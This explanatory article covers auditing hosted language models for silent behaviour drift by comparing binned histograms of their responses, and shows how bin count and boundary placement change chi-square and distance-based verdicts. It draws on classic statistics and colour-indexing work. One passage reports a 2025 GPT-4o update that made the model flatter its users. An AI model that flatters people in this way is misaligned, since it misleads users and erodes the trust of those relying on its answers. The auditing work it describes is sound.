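# Comparing Binned Histograms to Detect Silent Behaviour Drift Between Model Versions, and How the Choice of Bins Changes the Verdict

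## What a histogram comparison of two model versions is

A histogram comparison of two model versions is a statistical check on whether an AI model still behaves as an earlier version did. An analyst gives both versions the same inputs and measures each response, for example by its length in words. The analyst then divides the range of that measurement into non-overlapping bins and calculates the share of each version's responses that falls into each bin. These shares make up the version's histogram. If the two histograms differ by more than some limit, the verdict is that the versions behave differently.

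The method is useful for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because a provider can change a model without telling anyone. Silent drift is a change in behaviour that the provider has not announced, and it often happens under an unchanged model name. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) studied what providers disclose about such changes. They count an undisclosed change to a safety filter as a silent update even if the model itself stays the same, but exclude any change the provider documents. A new model under an old name is therefore not silent if the provider announces it. For example, DeepSeek (2026) announced a new release of its V4-Pro model in August 2026, and the notice included the words "Model names remain unchanged".

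### Why the model behind a name can change

A customer of a hosted model has no copy of it. The customer's program sends text and a model name to the provider's computers through an application programming interface (API) and receives text back. The provider decides what runs under that name.

Sometimes the provider has trained the model further. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT during the model's first year, each with new training and all under the same name. In other cases the weights, the numbers that training sets, stay the same and the provider changes the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's text. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a 3% drop on one evaluation to a single added instruction, which the company had meant only to shorten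 replies.

Providers can also quantise a model, which means storing its weights at lower numerical precision. This saves money and can affect the answers. One of the seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined discloses the precision at which it runs each model. Other changes are accidental. InfoQ (2025) reported that three overlapping infrastructure faults degraded Anthropic's Claude in August and September 2025. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) note in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that such faults affected 16% of requests to one Claude model at their peak and went unnoticed for weeks.

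An API response usually includes a model name, but this is only the provider's claim, and outsiders cannot check it. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of nine providers gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them is the one in its published safety evaluations. Users and auditors can sample the model's behaviour, but the samples vary even when nothing has changed. A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers.

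The probabilities also fluctuate. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" over two weeks and recorded the logarithms of the returned probabilities, called logprobs. Each logprob varied around its average, partly because the provider's machines process other customers' requests in the same batch, and partly because successive requests can run on different hardware.

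A single response therefore proves little, whether or not it matches an old one, so the auditor has to compare distributions. Let P be the distribution of responses from the old version and Q the distribution from the new one. The auditor can draw samples from each and wants to know whether P = Q. This differs from working out which of several known models is answering. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes the two problems: a provider may substitute another model, or the configuration behind one name may drift while the provider regards it as the same model throughout. Comparing P with Q requires no list of candidate models, but it cannot identify the cause of a difference.

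### From prompts to a verdict

The comparison begins with a choice of prompts. Both versions must receive the same ones, or differences between the prompts may explain differences between the outputs. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had gpt-4.1 judge an invented startup in September 2025 and again in September 2026. The model decided whether to invest and how much, 25 times for each of 216 founder profiles. The prompt files from the two years were identical byte for byte.

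Researchers disagree about what makes a good prompt. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) relies on ordinary natural-language prompts. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues consider the letter "x" enough, since retraining or quantisation typically changes all the weights and so affects the response to almost any prompt. But if one next token is clearly the most likely, a model at the least random setting will produce it every time, both before and after a small change, so the prompt can't reveal the change. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues therefore look for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied for most likely.

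Next, the analyst reduces each response to a measurement, such as its word count, a score for how strongly it refuses the request, or a category such as "answers" or "refuses". The measurement can also come from further inside the model, as a logprob or an activation (a number the network computes on the way to its answer). The analyst's access to the model limits the choice. Anyone can count words, but logprobs are available only where the API returns them. When Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues queried OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, 23% of the reachable endpoints returned logprobs. Activations require the weights, or help from whoever holds them.

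No later step can recover what the measurement leaves out. If a provider shortened answers at busy hours, the logprobs of the first token might not change, but a word count would show the difference at once. An incomplete measurement can even mislead about the direction of a change. Facchini also compared a DeepSeek model with its successor a year later, measuring the advantage of founders from elite universities. Among founders who got money, the advantage in the amount fell from about 30,400 to 9,400 euros, but the gap in how often the model funded founders at all rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. An analyst who measured only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

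The next step is to sort the measurements into bins. The number, widths and boundaries of the bins make up a grid, which must be the same for both versions. Categorical data already has a grid, since each category is a bin. For word counts, someone has to choose the grid, such as a new bin every 10 words or every 100. With 100-word bins, answers of 101 and 199 words count as equal, but answers of 199 and 200 words count as different.

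Real measurements often cluster on a small number of values, which makes the position of the bin boundaries more important. The euro amounts in Facchini's experiment could have taken a great many values, but most of the 2026 models used only 17 to 41 different amounts across 5,400 responses. Moving a boundary from just below one of these amounts to just above it would give a quite different histogram.

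The last step is to compare the shares and decide whether to report drift. The analyst may set a threshold in advance and report drift whenever the difference exceeds it, or use a statistical test. The permutation test is among the simplest. The analyst pools the responses of both versions, randomly splits them into two groups of the original sizes, and computes the difference again. Repeating this many times shows how large the difference tends to get by chance. If the shuffled groups seldom differ as much as the real versions do, chance is a poor explanation for the real difference. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues apply this test to average logprobs without bins, but the same shuffling works for histograms.

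A histogram comparison can give a false positive, detecting a change where there was none, or a false negative, missing a real change.

### Histogram intersection and total variation distance

Suppose an old version answers 70% of a set of requests, hedges on 20% and refuses 10%. The new version answers 60%, hedges on 20% and refuses 20%. The three outcomes are the bins.

| Outcome | Old share | New share | Smaller of the two | Absolute difference |
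|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Hedges | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Refuses | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

The histogram intersection is the sum of the smaller of the two shares in each bin, here 0.90. It is 1 for identical histograms and 0 for histograms with no overlap. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, here 0.10. The sum is halved because each displaced response is counted twice, once in the bin it left and once in the bin it entered.

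With pᵢ and qᵢ for the two versions' shares in bin i, the definitions are

intersection = Σ min(pᵢ, qᵢ)

total variation distance = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The smaller of two numbers equals half of their sum minus half of their absolute difference. Adding this up over all bins, where each set of shares sums to 1, gives

intersection = 1 − total variation distance.

For shares that sum to 1 the two scores thus carry the same information, and it makes no difference which version comes first.

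If each version always treats the same request in the same way, a distance of 0.10 means that at least a tenth of the requests had a different outcome. The number can be higher because opposite changes cancel out. For example, if 10 of 100 requests went from answer to refusal and the other 90 stayed the same, the distance would be 0.10. If 15 of those 90 had instead gone from answer to hedge and another 15 from hedge to answer, the shares would be the same as in the first case, but 40 requests would have changed.

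*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, measures drift as the probability that two consecutive versions choose a different outcome for the same request. This detects changes that cancel out in a histogram. But it also counts randomness as drift. If a model picked among the three outcomes at random on every request, in the old proportions, repeating a request would produce a different outcome 46% of the time. The model's overall share of each outcome would still stabilize as the sample grew.

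A middle way is to build one small histogram per prompt. As a baseline for their own method, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues gave models 100 algebra questions many times, took the absolute difference in accuracy on each question, and averaged those differences. Each histogram has only two bins, right and wrong, so the absolute difference in accuracy on a question is the total variation distance. Because the differences are absolute, gains on one question cannot cancel losses on another.

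### Whether, how much, and for the worse

A single score invites the reader to run together three questions: whether anything changed, how large the change is, and whether it does harm.

Whether a distance of 0.10 is evidence of change depends on the number of responses in each sample. Two samples of 100 responses each, both from the unchanged old version in the example, would on average be about 0.065 apart by chance alone. With 1,000 responses each, the average distance drops to about 0.02. A distance of 0.10 is therefore weak evidence of change with 100 responses per sample and strong evidence with 1,000. Comparing two samples from the same unchanged model is called a null test, and a drift score is hard to interpret without one.

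With enough responses, a test can detect changes that hardly matter. The logprob method of Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues can detect a single step of additional training. That sensitivity is useful for flagging changes, but a detection doesn't show how large the change is, and neither does a very low p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed).

The distance also doesn't measure harm. A version with shares of 60, 20 and 20% and one with shares of 80, 20 and 0%, which has stopped refusing, both lie 0.10 away from the old version. The first version's extra refusals are the problem if the requests were for help with homework, but the second's missing refusals are the problem if they were for help with making a weapon. *RADE* likewise cautions that a nonzero value of its own statistic only marks requests that somebody should inspect. A low score doesn't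 show that a version is harmless either. OpenAI's evaluations generally looked good before its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter its users, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on the launch tracked flattery.

Other definitions include harm. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reserves "behavioral drift" for unintended changes that can violate an application's requirements, such as lower accuracy, more refusals, or output that another program can no longer read. That suits a company protecting its own product, but an auditor who does not know every user's requirements will find the neutral definition easier to apply.

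Facchini repeated the gpt-4.1 experiment and addressed separately whether anything changed, by how much, and whether the change was harmful, though by comparing averages rather than histograms. A joint test for changes in nine effects of the founders' gender, origin and university gave p = 0.005. The advantage of an elite university fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations and was 0.38 in a further run five weeks later, so the model was fairly steady over that short period. The evidence for an overall change is stronger than the evidence for this particular decline, because none of the nine changes was significant by itself under the strictest correction. Facchini does not claim that the advantage was unfair to begin with, so it remains unclear whether its decline was an improvement.

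In the three-outcome example, the measurement determined the bins, but the analyst has to choose them for a word count, a refusal score, a logprob or an activation. A wide bin can hide a real change, because responses can shift within it without changing its share. Narrow bins, or a boundary close to a value the model often produces, can make chance variation or a trivial shift look like a change in behaviour.

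## How the choice of bins decides a test: the statistics since 1900

The standard test for comparing histograms is the chi-square test. Pearson (1900), in *On the criterion that a given system of deviations from the probable*, introduced it for a slightly different problem, which was to judge whether a set of counts fits a theory. For each bin, the analyst squares the difference between the observed and the expected count and divides by the expected count. The sum over all bins is the statistic:

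χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

One of Pearson's examples was a record of 26,306 throws of twelve dice, with 13 bins, one for each possible number of dice showing a five or a six. With fair dice the statistic would average 12, but it came to 43.9. Pearson put the probability of such a large value at 0.000016, so the dice were almost certainly biased.

### From one sample to two versions

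An auditor comparing two model versions has no theoretical counts, only two samples. If nothing has changed, the best estimate of the expected count in a bin is the average of the two observed counts. With samples of equal size and counts a and b, that average is (a + b)/2. Each version then contributes (a − b)²/(2(a + b)), and the two contributions add up to

χ² = Σ (a − b)² / (a + b).

To reach a verdict, the auditor must know how large this sum gets by chance. When the counts are large, it approximately follows the chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of bins. (The shares must sum to 1, so the last one follows from the others.) The distribution has a mean of k − 1 and a standard deviation of √(2(k − 1)). For an unchanged model, the limit that the sum exceeds in 5% of comparisons is 7.81 with 4 bins and 66.3 with 50.

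The chi-square approximation is poor when counts are small. *The Tale of Cochran's Rule* (Kroonenberg and Verbeek, 2018) examines a common rule of thumb that allows the test if no expected count is below 1 and at least 80% are 5 or more. Its opening example, with 12 patients and three treatments, breaks the rule because every expected count is below 5. The chi-square distribution gives p = 0.0498, just below the usual 5% limit. An exact calculation over every possible table with the same row and column totals gives p = 0.12.

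For two model versions, that exact calculation is a permutation test that runs through all the rearrangements rather than a random sample of them. Shuffling the version labels keeps the number of responses per version and the total in each bin fixed. Arias-Castro, Pelletier and Saligrama (2016), in *Remember the Curse of Dimensionality*, recommend permutation for the two-sample test because theoretical limits are unreliable in practice. *Minimax optimality of permutation tests* (2020) points out that sorting the data into bins does not affect the control of false positives. At the 5% level, an unchanged model fails the test at most 5% of the time, whether there are 3 bins or 300. This holds only if the auditor did not search for the grid that best separates the versions.

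The grid still has a large effect on how often the test detects a real change.

### Merging bins hides change

Suppose an analyst scores every response between 0 and 1, and the new version gives more extreme scores than the old one.

| Quarter of the scale | Old share | New share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 | +0.15 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.15 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.15 |
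| 0.75 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 | +0.15 |

With only two bins, split at 0.50, each half holds 50% of the responses in both versions. The histogram intersection is 1.0. The population stability index (PSI), a drift score from credit scoring, is 0. It is the sum over bins of the difference in shares times the logarithm of their ratio:

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

With four bins, the intersection falls to 0.70 and the PSI rises to about 0.42, well above the 0.25 that credit scorers often treat as a major shift. With 200 responses per version, the counts are 50, 50, 50, 50 for one version and 80, 20, 20, 80 for the other, so chi-square is about 39.6 on 3 degrees of freedom. An unchanged model would produce a value at least that large about once in 75 million comparisons. Collecting more responses would not help the two-bin grid detect the change, because the two halves hold equal shares of the underlying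 distributions, not just of the samples.

The loss follows from a simple inequality. Let d₁ and d₂ be the differences in share in two bins. Before a merger they contribute |d₁| + |d₂| to twice the total variation distance. Afterwards they contribute |d₁ + d₂|, and

|d₁ + d₂| ≤ |d₁| + |d₂|.

The two sides are equal unless d₁ and d₂ have opposite signs. Making a grid coarser by joining bins is a series of such mergers, so it can never increase the total variation distance, and it reduces the distance only if some merger combines a gain with a loss. In the example, the split at 0.50 joins +0.15 with −0.15 on each side, so the distance falls from 0.30 to 0. If the analyst instead joined the two outer quarters into one bin and the two inner quarters into another, the shares would go from 50 and 50% to 80 and 20%, and the distance would still be 0.30.

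Other common measures obey the same rule. An f-divergence is any measure of the form

D(P, Q) = Σ qᵢ f(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where f is a convex function (one whose graph never bends downwards) and f(1) = 0. Total variation comes from f(t) = ½|t − 1|, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from t ln t, PSI from (t − 1) ln t, and the two-sample chi-square, up to a factor for sample size, from (t − 1)²/(t + 1). When two bins merge, the new ratio of shares is a weighted average of the two old ratios. A convex function of an average is never larger than the average of the function's values, so the divergence cannot rise. Except for total variation, the measures listed here fall whenever the two ratios differ, even if both bins gained.

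If an analyst transforms the data from both versions in the same way, no f-divergence between them can increase, a result called the data processing inequality. Binning is one such transformation, and so is reducing a response to its word count. The divergence between two binned distributions is therefore a lower bound on the divergence between the distributions of the original measurements.

Merging bins also reduces the degrees of freedom, and with them the limit that the statistic has to exceed, so it does not always favour a verdict of no change. Pearson apparently thought it did. He reduced the 37 groups in a set of astronomical errors published by George Airy to 21, and remarked that this gave Airy's theoretical curve a better chance than it deserved. The curve still fitted badly. Pearson calculated that chance would produce such a poor fit once in 71 trials.

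Suppose the new shares in the four quarters were 30, 20, 20 and 30%, with 300 responses from each version. Four bins give a chi-square of about 6.1 and p = 0.11, not significant at the 5% level. Merging the two outer quarters into one bin and the two inner quarters into another leaves the statistic at 6.1 but reduces the degrees of freedom from 3 to 1, so p falls to 0.014. Two bins split at 0.50 give a statistic of 0 and p = 1. The test therefore detects drift in the same 600 responses with one choice of bins but not with the other two.

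### Splitting bins creates apparent change

The merging inequality holds for any two histograms, including those of two samples from an unchanged model. Splitting a bin can therefore increase the measured distance but never reduce it, and if the model has not changed, any increase is noise.

The amount of noise is easy to estimate. Take n responses per version and k equally likely bins. The difference between the two sample shares in one bin averages zero and has a variance of about 2(k − 1)/(k²n). If it is roughly normal, its average size is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. Adding up k such terms and halving the sum gives

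expected total variation distance ≈ √((k − 1)/(πn)).

| Bins | 200 responses per version | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

With 200 responses per version and 50 bins, the measured distance is typically 0.28 even when the model hasn't changed, nearly as large as the 0.30 for the real change in the four-quarter example. An auditor who reports drift whenever the distance exceeds 0.10 would get a false positive in most tests of an unchanged model with 10 bins, and in nearly all with 50.

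A calibrated test doesn't have this problem, but narrow bins can stop it from detecting changes. If the grid is so fine that no two responses share a bin, the intersection is 0 for any pair of samples, whether or not the model has changed. Every occupied bin adds 1 to the chi-square statistic, which equals 2n however the labels are shuffled. The permutation test therefore always gives p = 1, so it raises no false alarms but also misses every real change. Pearson derived a similar result for his test: "if we take a very great number of groups our test becomes illusory."

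Between these extremes, extra bins gradually weaken the test. Take the change from four equal quarters to 30, 20, 20 and 30% again, with 300 responses per version, and assume that scores are spread evenly within each quarter. Splitting the quarters further then reveals nothing new. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a given change. For a 5% chi-square test, power is approximately as follows:

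| Grid | Power |
|---|---|
| Two halves, split at 0.50 | 5% |
| Outer quarters against inner quarters | 70% |
| Four quarters | 50% |
| 12 equal bins | 30% |
| 48 equal bins | 15% |

The 5% in the first row is just the false-positive rate. In every row below the second, the change adds the same amount to the statistic, but the statistic's random variation grows with the number of bins.

Pearson's dice data show that a test for one specific bias can detect it more strongly than a general comparison of bins. The throws produced 106,602 fives and sixes, where fair dice would average 105,224. The total is 5.2 standard deviations above that average, and a deviation that large has a probability of about two in ten million with fair dice. The 13-bin test on the same throws gave a probability some eighty times larger. The more specific test only works if the analyst knows in advance what kind of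 bias to look for.

### The position of the boundaries

Two grids with bins of the same width can start at different points. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* instructs readers grouping data to choose the bin width first and then the starting point. With a width of one unit, for example, the bins could run from 12 to 13 and 13 to 14, or from 12.5 to 13.5 and 13.5 to 14.5.

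The starting point of the bins matters most when many values lie close to a boundary. Suppose an old version scores 0.49 on every request and a new one scores 0.51. With a boundary at 0.50, the two histograms do not overlap, and the total variation distance is 1. If a single bin runs from 0.40 to 0.60, it holds both scores and the histograms are identical. Bins can also hide a large change. If scores rose from 0.51 to 0.99, two bins split at 0.50 would show no difference.

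A less extreme case is more likely in practice. Suppose 130 of 200 old responses score below 0.50, including 60 at exactly 0.49. If those 60 move to 0.51 in the new version and the other scores stay the same, two bins split at 0.50 give a chi-square of 36 on 1 degree of freedom, which is very strong evidence of change. Moving the boundary to 0.52 reduces the statistic to 0.

A permutation test does not help here, because the two distributions do differ and the test correctly detects this. But a difference of 0.02 may have no practical importance, and it may not come from a change to the model, since different hardware can shift logprobs slightly.

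Narrower bins make such accidents more common. If the starting point of the bins is chosen at random, the probability that a boundary falls between two values 0.02 apart is 0.02 divided by the bin width. This probability is 8% for bins 0.25 wide, 20% for bins 0.10 wide, and 100% for bins 0.02 wide or narrower.

Boundaries also affect the detection of broad changes, and no placement is best for every change. Boero, Smith and Wallis (2004), in *Sensitivity of the Chi-Squared Goodness-of-Fit Test to the Partitioning of Data*, drew samples from various distributions and tested each against a standard normal distribution. In one experiment, with samples of 150 values and a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 1, the chi-square test with eight equally likely bins detected the difference 39% of the time. When they moved the boundaries outwards, so that the outermost bins were smaller, the detection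 rate rose to 55%. When the standard deviation was 0.8, the rate stayed near 60% after the same move.

Equally likely bins are the usual default. The US standards institute's handbook page, NIST's *Chi-square goodness-of-fit test*, recommends them because they generally give the most power. To compare two model versions, an analyst can pool the responses and place the boundaries so that each bin holds the same number. No bin is then empty in both versions, and the permutation test remains valid because shuffling the labels doesn't move the boundaries. Heavily repeated values can make equal counts impossible, because no boundary can separate equal responses.

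With categories, the analyst can even out the bins only by merging some of them. Uneven bins can seriously weaken chi-square, which divides by the expected count and so gives rare categories a lot of weight. Perkins, Tygert and Ward (2012), in *An introduction to how χ2 and classical exact tests often wildly misreport*, found that a test based on plain Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) often outperforms chi-square by an order of magnitude or more when the expected distribution is far from uniform. A language model's tokens are distributed this way, since a few are very common and most are rare.

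### How many bins: the rules at 200 responses

Statistical software usually chooses the number of bins with a rule designed for drawing histograms. Sturges's rule assumes that the counts in a bell-shaped histogram resemble binomial coefficients, which gives 1 + log₂ n bins for n observations. Scott's rule sets the bin width at 3.49 standard deviations divided by the cube root of n. The Freedman–Diaconis rule uses twice the interquartile range (the span of the middle half of the data) divided by the cube root of n, so a few extreme values hardly affect the width.

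Mann and Wald (1942), in *On the choice of the number of class intervals*, were interested in testing instead. They measured a change by the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, where the cumulative distribution at x is the share of values up to x. Their formula for the number of equally likely bins is

k = 4 (2(n − 1)² / C²)^(1/5),

where C is 1.645 for a test at the 5% level. This number has a worst-case guarantee. The test has at least an even chance of detecting every change above a certain size, while with any other number of bins there is some change above that size for which the chance is lower. At n = 200 the formula gives 31 bins and a gap of about 0.16.

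| Rule | Purpose | Bins at n = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Sturges | Drawing | 9 |
| Scott, for normal data | Drawing | about 10 |
| Freedman–Diaconis, for normal data | Drawing | about 12 |
| NIST's 2n^(2/5) | Testing | about 17 |
| Mann and Wald | Testing | 31 |

The noise formula gives an expected distance of 0.11 with 9 bins and 0.22 with 31 for an unchanged model at n = 200 per version. A fixed drift threshold of 0.15 would therefore typically pass the unchanged model if the analyst's software used the binning rule that gives 9 bins, and flag drift if it used the rule that gives 31.

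There are good reasons to doubt the figure of 31. The formula assumes that one of the two distributions is known exactly. When both are samples, 200 responses per version carry about as much information as 100 responses compared with a known distribution, for which the formula gives 24 bins. The formula also aims for only an even chance of detection. Harrison (1979), in *Choosing the Optimum Number of Classes*, extended the method to other levels of power. The sample size is probably not a problem. Mann and Wald showed that their approximation was satisfactory from 450 observations at the 5% level, and according to Boero and colleagues, they suggested that it holds roughly down to 200 and perhaps well below.

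A more basic objection is that the worst case may not resemble any change that actually happens. Williams argued in 1950 that one could halve Mann and Wald's number of bins with little loss. In a 2007 master's thesis, *On the Choice of the Number of Classes*, Zhou ran simulations with normal, exponential and uniform distributions and used 13 bins at n = 200. When Boero and colleagues changed the standard deviation in their experiments at n = 150, power peaked at between 4 and 10 bins for most alternatives, while the formula gives 28. Beyond 10 bins, power fell considerably if the spread had shrunk but hardly changed if it had grown.

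Some results favour more bins. Boero and colleagues report that Kallenberg, Schriever and Oosterhoff (1985), in *The Number of Classes in Chi-Squared Goodness-of-Fit Tests*, preferred 15 equally likely bins at n = 50 and 20 at n = 100 for distributions with heavy tails, meaning many extreme values. Boero and colleagues describe the overall evidence as often contradictory.

Specifying the kind of change resolves much of the contradiction. Quine and Robinson (1985), in *Efficiencies of Chi-Square and Likelihood Ratio Goodness-of-Fit Tests*, concluded that the number of bins should not be very large if one suitably restricts the changes considered. If a retrained model writes longer answers in general, ten bins for the word count will probably detect the change better than 31. But if it starts giving a stock refusal of exactly 23 words, the change is a narrow spike that wide bins would dilute.

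### Why drawing and testing call for different grids

The number of bins should grow faster with sample size for testing than for drawing a histogram. For a smooth distribution of a single measurement, the best number is proportional to n^(1/3) for drawing and n^(2/5) for testing, where n is the sample size. At n = 100,000, these powers are about 46 and 100.

Both goals involve a compromise between detail and noise. Suppose the measurement runs from 0 to 1 and its density, the smooth curve that the histogram approximates, has a limited slope. Within a bin of width 1/k, the density can vary by an amount proportional to 1/k. The histogram flattens this variation, which gives a squared error of about 1/k², ignoring constants.

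In a histogram drawn for display, the height of every bar should be accurate. With n observations in k bins, the squared sampling error totals about k/n, and the squared error from grouping values into bins is about 1/k². Setting the two equal gives k = n^(1/3).

A test only has to give a yes or a no. Arias-Castro and colleagues analyse the sum of squared differences in counts, Σ(a − b)². If the model is unchanged and the bins are equally likely, this sum averages 2n(1 − 1/k). The analyst can subtract this predictable average, so only the fluctuation around it can obscure a change. On the scale of squared error, the fluctuation is about √k/n instead of k/n. Setting 1/k² equal to √k/n gives k = n^(2/5), so a test can use narrower bins.

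In one dimension, with densities of limited slope, the smallest gap between two densities that a test can reliably detect is proportional to n^(−2/5), where the gap is the square root of the integrated squared difference. A chi-square test with about n^(2/5) bins achieves this rate, which is minimax, meaning that no test has a better worst-case guarantee, apart from a constant factor. The Russian statistician Yuri Ingster proved this for a sample compared with a known distribution, and Arias-Castro and colleagues extended the result to two samples and any number of dimensions. *Minimax optimality of permutation tests* proves that a binned test calibrated by permutation achieves the same rate, even when the two samples differ in size.

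These results give the rate at which the number of bins should grow with the sample size n, but not the constant that multiplies it. The bin counts from Mann and Wald's formula and NIST's rule also grow as n^(2/5), but the formula gives nearly twice as many bins as the rule. The exponent depends on how smooth the densities are. The best number of bins is proportional to n^(2/(4s+1)), where s measures smoothness (s = 1 for a density with limited slope, and higher for smoother ones). At n = 100,000, this expression is about 13 for s = 2 and about 2,150 for s = ½. An auditor rarely knows s, but can test several bin widths together with little loss of statistical power.

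The theory also assumes that the measurement has a density. That is a reasonable approximation for logprobs, but not for the investment amounts in Facchini's experiment, where most models used a few dozen round figures. For such data, giving each common value its own bin makes more sense than looking for the right width.

Binning gets much harder when each response has several measurements. With n responses and d measurements per response, the best number of bins along each axis is proportional to n^(2/(4s+d)), and the smallest detectable gap is proportional to n^(−2s/(4s+d)). When s = 1, halving the detectable gap takes about 6 times as many responses with one measurement, 128 times as many with ten, and more than four quadrillion times as many with a hundred.

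Most of a high-dimensional space contains no data. If responses were spread evenly over 20 measurements, each running from 0 to 1, only about one response in a million would have all 20 values between 0.25 and 0.75. Two versions could differ completely in that region, and a sample of 10,000 responses would almost certainly not show it, whatever the grid or the test.

Real data may be easier to handle, because measurements are often related to one another. Arias-Castro and colleagues show that if the responses lie on a surface with only a few dimensions, the surface's dimension replaces d in these formulas, including the one for the bin width.

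## 1991: histogram intersection for recognising objects by colour

Colour has only three dimensions, few enough for a grid of bins to work well. In *Color Indexing*, Swain and Ballard (1991) used such a grid to let a robot recognise familiar objects, such as a cereal box or a shirt. Most recognition programs of the time relied on shape, which can take elaborate computation and usually looks different from different angles. Swain and Ballard instead counted the pixels of each colour in a picture and compared the counts with those stored for each known object, using a measure they introduced called histogram intersection.

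### The colour grid and the match value

A camera records each pixel as a red, a green and a blue signal, r, g and b. Swain and Ballard converted these signals into three "opponent" axes, similar to those of human vision:

red–green = r − g

blue–yellow = 2b − r − g

white–black = r + g + b

They divided the red–green and blue–yellow axes into 16 sections each and the white–black axis into 8, which makes 2,048 bins. Brightness got fewer sections because shadows and the distance to the lamp affect it more. Most of the bins cannot hold a pixel. For example, a pixel of maximum brightness is white, so its other two values are zero. That leaves 512 accessible bins, of which only about 200 received an appreciable number of pixels.

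Let Iᵢ be the number of pixels in bin i of a new picture, and Mᵢ the number in the stored histogram of a known object. The score is

match value = Σ min(Iᵢ, Mᵢ) / Σ Mᵢ.

The background does not lower the match value, because the formula divides by the stored object's total. Suppose a stored box has 600 red and 400 white pixels, and a new picture shows the same box against 3,000 green pixels. The match value is (600 + 400)/1,000 = 1. Converting both histograms to shares first would have given an intersection of 0.25. A background pixel raises the match value only if it has one of the object's colours and the picture would otherwise contain fewer pixels of that colour than the stored object does.

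When both histograms have the same total, the match value equals the intersection of their shares, which is 1 minus the total variation distance. When the totals differ, this relation fails, and the match value also depends on which histogram is stored.

A drift test has no background to ignore, so the analyst should compare shares rather than raw counts. If an auditor applied the 1991 formula to the raw counts of 1,000 old responses and 4,000 new ones, the score could be a perfect 1 even if three-quarters of the new responses were of a kind the old version never gave.

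### Accuracy on grids from 64 to 8,125 bins

Swain and Ballard stored histograms of 66 objects, mostly packaged groceries and clothes, and compared 32 new pictures with all of them. The correct object had the highest match value for 29 pictures and the second highest for the other three. In all three errors, the object with the highest value had fewer pixels than the correct one. For instance, a box of Raisin Bran was mistaken for a Campbell's soup. Dividing by the stored total has the drawback of favouring small objects, because all their colours are easier to find somewhere in a picture.

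Swain and Ballard compared conditions using the average match percentile, which is the percentage of the other 65 objects that score below the correct one, averaged over the 32 pictures. Perfect recognition gives 100 and guessing gives 50. The standard grid scored 99.9. When they cut away five-ninths of each picture, the correct object still came first for 22 pictures and never ranked below third, and the average match percentile was 99.3.

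They then varied the grid from 8 × 8 × 4 bins (64 accessible) to 40 × 40 × 20 bins (8,125 accessible). The percentile hardly changed and stayed above 99.

Their explanation is that shading and camera noise spread the pixels of an evenly coloured surface over neighbouring bins in much the same way each time. On a very fine grid, a point on a red box may land in different bins in two pictures, but other points on the box take its place, so the counts still agree.

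The percentile is a lenient measure, however. It would still have been 99.0 if 20 of the 32 correct objects had come second instead of first. With pictures of 16 × 11 pixels, the correct object came first 15 times, and the percentile was still 97.8. The experiment shows that the correct object stayed near the top on every grid, but some grids may have produced noticeably more errors.

*Comparative study of histogram distance measures for re-identification* (Marín-Reyes, Lorenzo-Navarro and Castrillón-Santana, 2016) supports the finding. The researchers tried to recognise people across cameras by the colours of their clothes. On average over four sets of images, intersection ranked the candidates about equally well with 16, 32, 64 and 128 bins. The Kullback–Leibler divergence did worse with more bins, because the researchers skipped every bin that was empty in either histogram, and fine grids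 have many empty bins.

### How a change of lighting moves pixels between bins

Swain and Ballard simulated changes in lighting by multiplying all pixel values by a constant between 0.4 and 1.6, capping the results at 255, the camera's maximum. At 0.4, the average match percentile fell to 61.7, not much better than guessing. They estimated that the method could tolerate brightness errors of about 15% in either direction.

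The white–black axis runs from 0 to 765, so with 8 bins each is about 96 wide, and two of the boundaries are at 382.5 and about 478. Suppose a grey surface has values spread evenly from 400 to 500. If the light dims by 10%, the values run from 360 to 450. A quarter of the pixels are now below 382.5, in a bin that was empty before, and the match value is 0.75. If the light dims by 60%, the values run from 160 to 200. All the pixels are then in bins that were empty before, so the match value is 0, although the surface is the same and every pixel has changed by the same factor.

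Narrower bins make the match value more sensitive to dimming. With 20 sections, as in the finest grid Swain and Ballard tried, the same 10% change reduces it to 0.53.

As a remedy, they divided each signal by the sum of all three:

r′ = r / (r + g + b), g′ = g / (r + g + b).

If the light dims and all three signals fall by the same factor, r′ and g′ stay the same. An 8 × 8 grid on these two axes reached a percentile of 98.0. However, white, grey and black surfaces become indistinguishable.

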